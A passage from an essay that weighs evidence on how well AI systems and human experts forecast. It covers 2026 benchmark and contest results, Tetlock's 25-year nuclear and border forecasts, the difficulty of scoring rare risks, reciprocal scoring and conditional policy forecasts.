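In other 2026 experiments, training also helped small models match much larger ones. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) improved a 32-billion-parameter model's Brier score by 27% and halved its calibration error, and the model then outperformed one seven times its size. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* describes work with the British company Mantic, in which training on about 10,000 yes-or-no questions made GPT-OSS-120B slightly better at forecasting than the leading general-purpose models.

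An AI model can beat others without forecasting well. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to do its own research on 2,113 Polymarket questions. On 265 later questions it scored 0.254 (lower is better), and they describe it as ahead of every frontier model they tested, including Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256. But none of the models did better than answering 50% every time, which would have scored 0.25, and the market scored 0.189. A low score was hard to achieve because the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that traders considered uncertain.

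Giving the models the market price brought their scores close to the market's. It improved the frontier models' scores by 0.055 to 0.075, several times the largest training effect that Afifi and colleagues measured. A government facing a new decision may have no such price.

One of their published examples also shows that a forecast can score well despite poor research. In June 2026, the question was whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. The filter against leaks blocked both pages the trained model tried to open in its first five steps, and one of its searches returned an article from August 2024. The model forecast a 20% chance of a meeting. None took place, so it earned a good score of 0.04. This kind of luck should mostly average out over thousands of questions, but not over the few high-stakes decisions in a minister's career.

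### Machine forecasters against people

The best-known comparison of AI models with human forecasters is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Half of a forecaster's score comes from "dataset" questions, which a program generates from sources such as economic statistics and share prices, and the other half comes from "market" questions, which prediction platforms supply. According to Epoch AI, scores are adjusted for difficulty, with 100% being perfect and 50% being what an uninformed guess gets.

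The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In March 2026, superforecasters still led the nearest AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. By July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. The superforecasters' median forecast still ranked first overall, scoring 69.3 in the table described in Lightning Rod Labs' *AI reaches human superforecaster range*, but a system from Cassi AI had become the first AI to overtake it on market questions. In a preliminary table for dataset questions, 17 entries ranked ahead of the superforecasters.

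"Statistically indistinguishable" means only that the test failed to find a difference, and the human data are limited. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions from the ones AI systems now answer. *The copier line*, an analysis of the scoring program, points out that their 57 resolved market questions count for as much as their 521 dataset questions. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that new AI systems enter every two weeks, so one may eventually beat the human score by chance. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute also says its own comparison grows less reliable with time. The institute plans to survey superforecasters again this autumn.

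Metaculus runs contests in which people and AI systems answer the same questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that Metaculus's professional forecasters beat a team of the best AI systems in four quarterly contests in a row. The gap was 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024 and 20.0 in the second quarter of 2025, so the AI systems were not catching up over that period. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) reported that the professionals were still ahead and projected that AI would pass them by the middle of 2027.

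On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, with people third and fourth. One question asked whether a hantavirus outbreak would affect at least five people who had not been passengers on a particular ship, which is close to what a health ministry would want to know. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the system.

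Hindustan Times cautions that the contest covers only four months and its entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares such wins to exhibition results rather than strict head-to-head tests. Even so, AI systems now seem close to the best people on questions that resolve within a few months.

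### Ranking new ventures

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, tested forecasts that resemble an investor's decisions. They chose 30 American technology projects on Kickstarter, a website where people pay in advance for products that don't exist yet. The campaigns began after the AI models' training data ended and were still running when the forecasts were made, so nobody could look up the results. Because Kickstarter campaigns last at most 60 days, the researchers had the answers within about two months.

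Each AI model compared every pair of projects, in both orders, and judged which would raise more money. The 870 comparisons produced a complete ranking. The models competed against 346 managers, who compared projects using the same information, and three investors with business degrees, who ranked the projects under supervision and without technology.

The people's rankings had correlations between 0.04 and 0.45 with the actual ranking. Several AI models exceeded 0.60, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.74. Gemini put about 79% of pairs of projects in the right order, compared with roughly 60% for the best person and 50% for guessing. Thirty projects is a small sample, so the 95% interval for Gemini's correlation is wide, about 0.52 to 0.87 by a standard calculation. But Csaszar and colleagues found the advantage over people statistically significant, and it didn't depend on one exceptional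 model.

*AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* (Smelser, 2026) reports that adding people's judgements made the forecasts less accurate than the AI's alone. It also quotes Csaszar as saying that the study doesn't show AI has reached its "chess moment" in strategy.

These results count somewhat against Tom Reed's argument that customers' preferences don't exist as data until they buy. Without sales records from the finished campaigns, the models predicted quite well which new products people would pay for. But they had probably learned from descriptions of thousands of earlier products, and Kickstarter buyers may respond to a new gadget much as they did to the last one. The test also measured only how much money each project raised. A project can raise a lot and never deliver the product, and investors may need years to find out whether a company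 was worth backing.

### Questions that decisions depend on

Practice questions can be unrepresentative even when no answers leak. Each question needs a clear answer by a fixed date, and someone has to find it interesting enough to ask. "Will this merger turn out to have been a mistake?" is a poor practice question because people may still disagree about the answer ten years later. Chandak and colleagues, citing Paleka's work, report that prediction platforms have too many questions about American politics and that each platform has its own bias, such as toward cryptocurrency prices on Polymarket and sport on Kalshi. In Afifi's training set, 74% of the questions concerned politics, cryptocurrency or finance. News articles cover more subjects, but they still leave out whatever journalists didn't report.

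Decisions also require conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if someone takes a particular action. A minister needs to know how many people will die if she closes schools and how many if she doesn't. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts it consulted expected gradual improvement, but thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters at conditional forecasting. This skill is also harder to practice, because only the forecast for the chosen action resolves.

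A minister can misjudge a policy from conditional forecasts even when the forecaster has a perfect record. Suppose a mild epidemic kills 1,000 people with schools open and 800 with schools closed, while a severe one kills 10,000 with schools open and 8,000 with schools closed. The government closes schools only in severe epidemics. Before anyone knows how severe the next epidemic will be, an accurate forecaster predicts 8,000 deaths if schools close and 1,000 if they stay open, and both forecasts are always right. A minister who mistook the difference for the effect of closing schools would conclude that closures cause 7,000 deaths, when in a severe epidemic they prevent 2,000.

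Training a forecaster only on what happened would not correct this, because the misleading numbers get the best possible score. Practice questions about randomised experiments would avoid the problem, since these experiments assign the treatment at random and the difference in results between the groups shows its effect. There are many such experiments in medicine, but very few on school closures and none on wars.

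## Forecasting far ahead and at small probabilities

A minister who practises on questions that resolve within months may become good at predicting next month's hospital admissions. But whether she should close schools also depends on what happens years later, and on dangers that may have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring. Her practice will help with these only if they are predictable enough for good judgement to help. Kahneman and Klein doubted that the distant political future was predictable enough, partly because of Philip Tetlock's studies of expert forecasters. The main part of that work covered forecasts of up to five years, but Tetlock has since scored some 25-year forecasts.

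### Twenty-five years of political forecasts

*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results and corrects a common account of the earlier work. That work showed that experts struggled to outperform well-informed people from other fields, and to beat simple extrapolation when forecasting changes of leader, policies and economic indicators. It never showed that they did no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, as is often claimed. The experts' accuracy fell as events became further in the future, at a rate that depended on the region, the period and the kind of event.

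The 25-year forecasts came from a small side project with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They gave probabilities for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. In both years they judged whether each of 21 countries or groups would set off at least one nuclear test explosion and then openly declare that it had nuclear weapons. In 1997 they also judged 40 possible secessions and border changes. Tetlock and colleagues chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gave the forecasters a fair chance. The forecasters had only about a minute for each country.

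The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better. The "average rate" column shows the score for always predicting the share of cases that actually changed in that period. That standard is demanding because nobody could have known the share in advance.

| Subject and distance | Experts on the subject | Other forecasters | Average rate | Always "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
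| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

The nuclear experts forecast well even 25 years ahead. On average they gave a 72% chance to the declarations that happened in that time and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for the other forecasters. One of them wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea followed in 2006.

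Expertise on borders made no difference to accuracy. The experts gave an average chance of 37% to the changes that happened within 25 years, slightly less than the 41% from everyone else. As forecasts looked further ahead, errors about borders grew 2.5 times as fast as errors about nuclear weapons. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that building a bomb relies on much better-defined principles than the politics of moving a border. A weapons programme also takes years, and other governments watch for it.

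This record is thin because the experts' success depends largely on three cases: India, Pakistan and North Korea, the only countries whose nuclear status changed. The statistical test treated 126 combinations of country, starting year and period as separate results, which probably makes the experts' advantage look more certain than it is. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge other faults, including small samples, crude measures of expertise and a scale that offered nothing between 0 and 10%. They describe the study as a reason to do better ones.

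Few older forecasts can fill the gap. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a review by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, explains that many are too imprecise to judge, and that others are hard to check because the necessary figures are secret or no longer collected. Language models are too new to have a long forecasting record. Nobody can fairly test one on questions from 1997 unless its training text stops there, because later text describes what happened.

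### Are good near forecasters good far forecasters?

If skill at short-range forecasting predicted skill at long-range forecasting, a government could choose its long-range advisers by their results over the next year. Tetlock's study gives some evidence that it does. The nuclear experts did better than the others at both 5 and 25 years, while the border experts had no advantage at either range. But the study compares groups answering the same type of question at different ranges. It doesn't show that someone who is good at forecasting monthly hospital admissions would be good at forecasting the next pandemic.

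In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast threats to humanity over periods ranging from the next few years to the end of the century. The experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, hardly changed either group's views.

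The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 of the 172 questions that had known outcomes by then, all of them short-term. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. However, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy substantially, but the median still did not beat the trend rule.

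The researchers then compared each person's accuracy on these questions with their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so people who were good at short-term questions were about as worried about the distant future as others. We can't yet tell whether they were more accurate about it, because the questions about 2100 remain unresolved. Scores from 38 questions are also a noisy measure of skill, which would tend to hide a weak relationship. The next group of questions resolves in 2030, when researchers can check whether the people who did well over two or three years also did well over eight.

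### How far chaos limits foresight

Tetlock's results bear on Barak and Edelman's claim that chaos makes sophisticated forecasting less valuable as the horizon grows, until it is no better than a simple rule of thumb. A reader who replied to their essay argued that this misapplies the theory of chaos. A chaotic system loses all trace of its starting point if it has to stay within a limited range. Any quantity that keeps returning to a normal level behaves similarly. Suppose unemployment is 5 percentage points above normal and the gap shrinks by a fifth each year. Only 1.6 points remain after 5 years and 0.02 after 25, by which time today's figure is useless and a forecaster may as well predict the normal level.

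But technology and resources have no normal level to return to, or at least none that humanity is near. An economy that grows at 3% a year instead of 2% is 28% larger after 25 years and 2.7 times as large after a century. The reader concluded that long-term planning could still give an AI system a large advantage. The essay's side replied that the future has a predictable part, which a fairly simple rule captures best, and a chaotic part, which is just noise in the long run. A complicated rule is more sensitive to the noise, so the simple one should do better over long periods.

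The tournament's results fit that answer quite well. Extending the trend was at least as good as the judgement of skilled people, although the test covered only a few years and many of its questions were about things that change slowly. Fairly simple projections can also work for decades, as with population. A 1980 forecast in Open Philanthropy's review put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and the real figure was about 6.1 billion.

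Technology kept growing, but forecasters misjudged how fast. They underestimated AI progress, with superforecasters giving an average chance of 9.7% to the results that AI systems achieved on four tests of ability, and experts giving 24.6%. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. The machines captured about 10,000 tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 320,000 and the experts' was 600,000. Decades of growth can make a good plan more valuable without making it easier to identify.

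Forecasts about nuclear weapons are the best evidence against a strong version of Barak and Edelman's claim, since the experts clearly beat both simple rules after 25 years. But their advantage may not have come from elaborate reasoning. Tetlock and colleagues think a handful of questions could reproduce much of it: whether the country has an active weapons programme, whether it believes its survival is at risk, and whether alliances could reassure it or sanctions or aid could persuade it to stop. If so, knowing what to look for helped over 25 years, but it is doubtful that a system able to process a thousand times as much information would have done much better.

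Forecasts about borders are closer to what Barak and Edelman describe. Specialised knowledge did not improve them, and if errors kept growing as they had, forecasts looking just over 50 years ahead would be no better than saying 50% every time. That estimate means little because it is projected from only three time horizons. At 25 years, the forecasters still did better than they would have by always giving the average rate, so their forecasts still contained some useful information about borders.

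### Why small risks are hard to score

Suppose a government could spend £1 billion on a measure that would certainly prevent a disaster costing £500 billion. If the chance of the disaster is 1 in 100, the measure prevents an expected loss of £5 billion and is well worth the money. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, it prevents an expected loss of only £0.5 billion, so it isn't worth the money. If one adviser says the chance is 1 in 100 and another says 1 in 1,000, the government would like to know which to believe.

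Ruling out a 1% chance of disaster per question with 95% confidence would take about 300 comparable questions without a disaster, by the calculation behind the rule of three. If the questions came once a year, that would take three centuries. Even if the true chance is only 0.1%, there is about a 26% chance of at least one disaster in 300 questions, and the record would then not rule out 1%.

Brier scores barely separate the two advisers. When the real chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected difference between their scores on each question is

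(0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081

By comparison, a single forecast of 70% scores 0.09 or 0.49 depending on what happens, a difference almost 5,000 times as large. So in an average over mixed questions, luck on the ordinary ones will hide any skill at judging the rare ones. The more confident adviser also gains only 0.000099 on each question without a disaster, and she loses 0.0179 when one happens, which cancels the gains from about 181 questions.

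Tetlock and colleagues recommend a different measure for extreme risks, the logarithmic score. It is

−ln(p)

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. If the disaster occurs, the adviser who said 1 in 1,000 scores 6.9 and the one who said 1 in 100 scores 4.6, while their Brier scores would be almost equal, at 0.998 and 0.980. The logarithmic score gives forecasters a much stronger reason not to dismiss a catastrophe. But it can't make disasters more frequent, so the government would still need about 300 questions to tell the advisers apart.

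The 1997 forecasts of nuclear war show that a single event can change how forecasters rank. The nuclear experts gave an average chance of 5% that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10 years, and the other forecasters gave 13%. Nobody did, so the experts scored better. Tetlock and colleagues then recalculated the scores for an imaginary history in which a war broke out before 2007. The experts would have scored 0.85 and the others 0.73, where a lower score is better.

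The forecasters who thought nuclear deterrence was fragile gave higher chances of war and scored worse. This doesn't show that deterrence is robust, because even with a 5% risk of war every year, there would be a 28% chance of getting through 25 years without one. The two groups gave similar chances of war over a century, 40% and 42%, and those forecasts will not resolve until 2097.

Researchers can at least check whether forecasts for different periods are consistent. If the risk of war stays constant, a 5% chance per decade implies a 40% chance over a century (1 − 0.95¹⁰), which matches the experts' average. A 13% chance per decade implies 75%, far above the 42% that the other forecasters gave. Part of that gap may come from averaging forecasters who disagreed, or from forecasters expecting the risk to fall. Training on news questions has made an AI model's long-term predictions more consistent.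 But consistency is a weak test, because someone who gives 0% for every period would pass.

### Predicting other forecasters

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose a way to score forecasts when the outcome will arrive too late or never. They recruit forecasters with strong records, divide them into two groups that don't communicate, and ask each person to predict the other group's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. If everyone expects the other group to work hard and report its best estimate, the best way to win is to do the same. The organisers can pay the prizes immediately, even for a question about the next century.

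In a randomised experiment, researchers tested the method on questions whose answers they could check. People who had to predict other forecasters were about as accurate as people scored on the real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group with neither incentive. This is good evidence that the method makes people try harder to be right, although the paper had not been peer reviewed.

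The method has a weakness, because any answer wins if everybody gives it. Karger and colleagues give the example of Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next hundred years. They can answer 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work, and they win only if all three agree. Once all three give the same answer, whichever it is, nobody gains by being the only one to change. But if Bob and Charlie know that at least one of the three always does the serious work, and that serious work leads everyone to the same answer, they have to do it too in order to win.

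A forecaster may also keep quiet about something only she knows. If she finds a report in a language that few others read, mentioning it could move her further from the other group's median. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams for this reason. If each of 50 people in the other group has an independent 10% chance of finding the report, the chance that they all miss it is only about 0.5%.

Large teams don't help if everyone makes the same mistake. In the tournament on existential risk, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did reach it. Someone whose prize depended on predicting the superforecasters' answer would have done best to say about 2.3% too. Karger and colleagues expect people with strong records to have little shared bias, but those records come mostly from questions about the near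 future, and the tournament showed no link between accuracy on such questions and views about distant risks.

The choice of score could therefore affect which warnings a government hears. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that in that tournament, the people who best predicted others' views gave lower chances of catastrophe. They may have been better judges of the risk, or simply closer to the prevailing opinion. Reciprocal scoring alone cannot show which, though outcomes eventually could. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock make a more modest case for such methods in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, arguing that even small improvements, limited to plans for the next one to five years, could save enough lives to be very valuable.

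### Forecasting the option nobody chooses

A minister choosing between options needs a forecast for each, but even accurate forecasts can mislead her about a policy's effect, as with the school closures that happened only in severe epidemics. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that markets for betting on what will happen if a government adopts a policy have the same problem. Karger and colleagues discuss the example of mask mandates, which a government may introduce only if an epidemic gets very bad.

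Their remedy is to ask about a policy that starts immediately, with everything else unchanged. The forecaster no longer has to imagine what would lead the government to adopt it. She also makes a forecast without the policy, and the difference between the two forecasts is her estimate of the policy's effect.

The comparison can still understate a policy's effect, because the government may adopt the policy later anyway. Suppose that 500,000 people will die without a mandate and 400,000 with one, and that there is a 40% chance of a mandate soon enough to have its full effect. A forecast that assumes nothing about the mandate is then 460,000 deaths, so an immediate mandate seems to save 60,000 lives instead of 100,000. Karger and colleagues suggest avoiding this by also asking what would happen if the government did not adopt the policy at once. To remove the error completely, the question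 would have to exclude later adoption as well.

Since real outcomes can't test both forecasts, Karger and colleagues used reciprocal scoring in a second study. During the COVID-19 pandemic, they asked superforecasters to predict each other's estimates of how 13 American policies would affect deaths, and used the answers to rank the policies. They say the recommendations hold up with hindsight. This is encouraging because the ranking was available while governments were still choosing. But the later research also had to estimate what would have happened under policies that governments didn't adopt.

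The tests in which AI systems did worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones could score only the forecasts whose conditions came true. If governments choose an option 5% of the time, a hundred pairs of forecasts, one for that option and one for the alternative, will produce about five results for the option and 95 for the alternative. A system could score very well on average and still be badly wrong about what the rarely chosen option would do.
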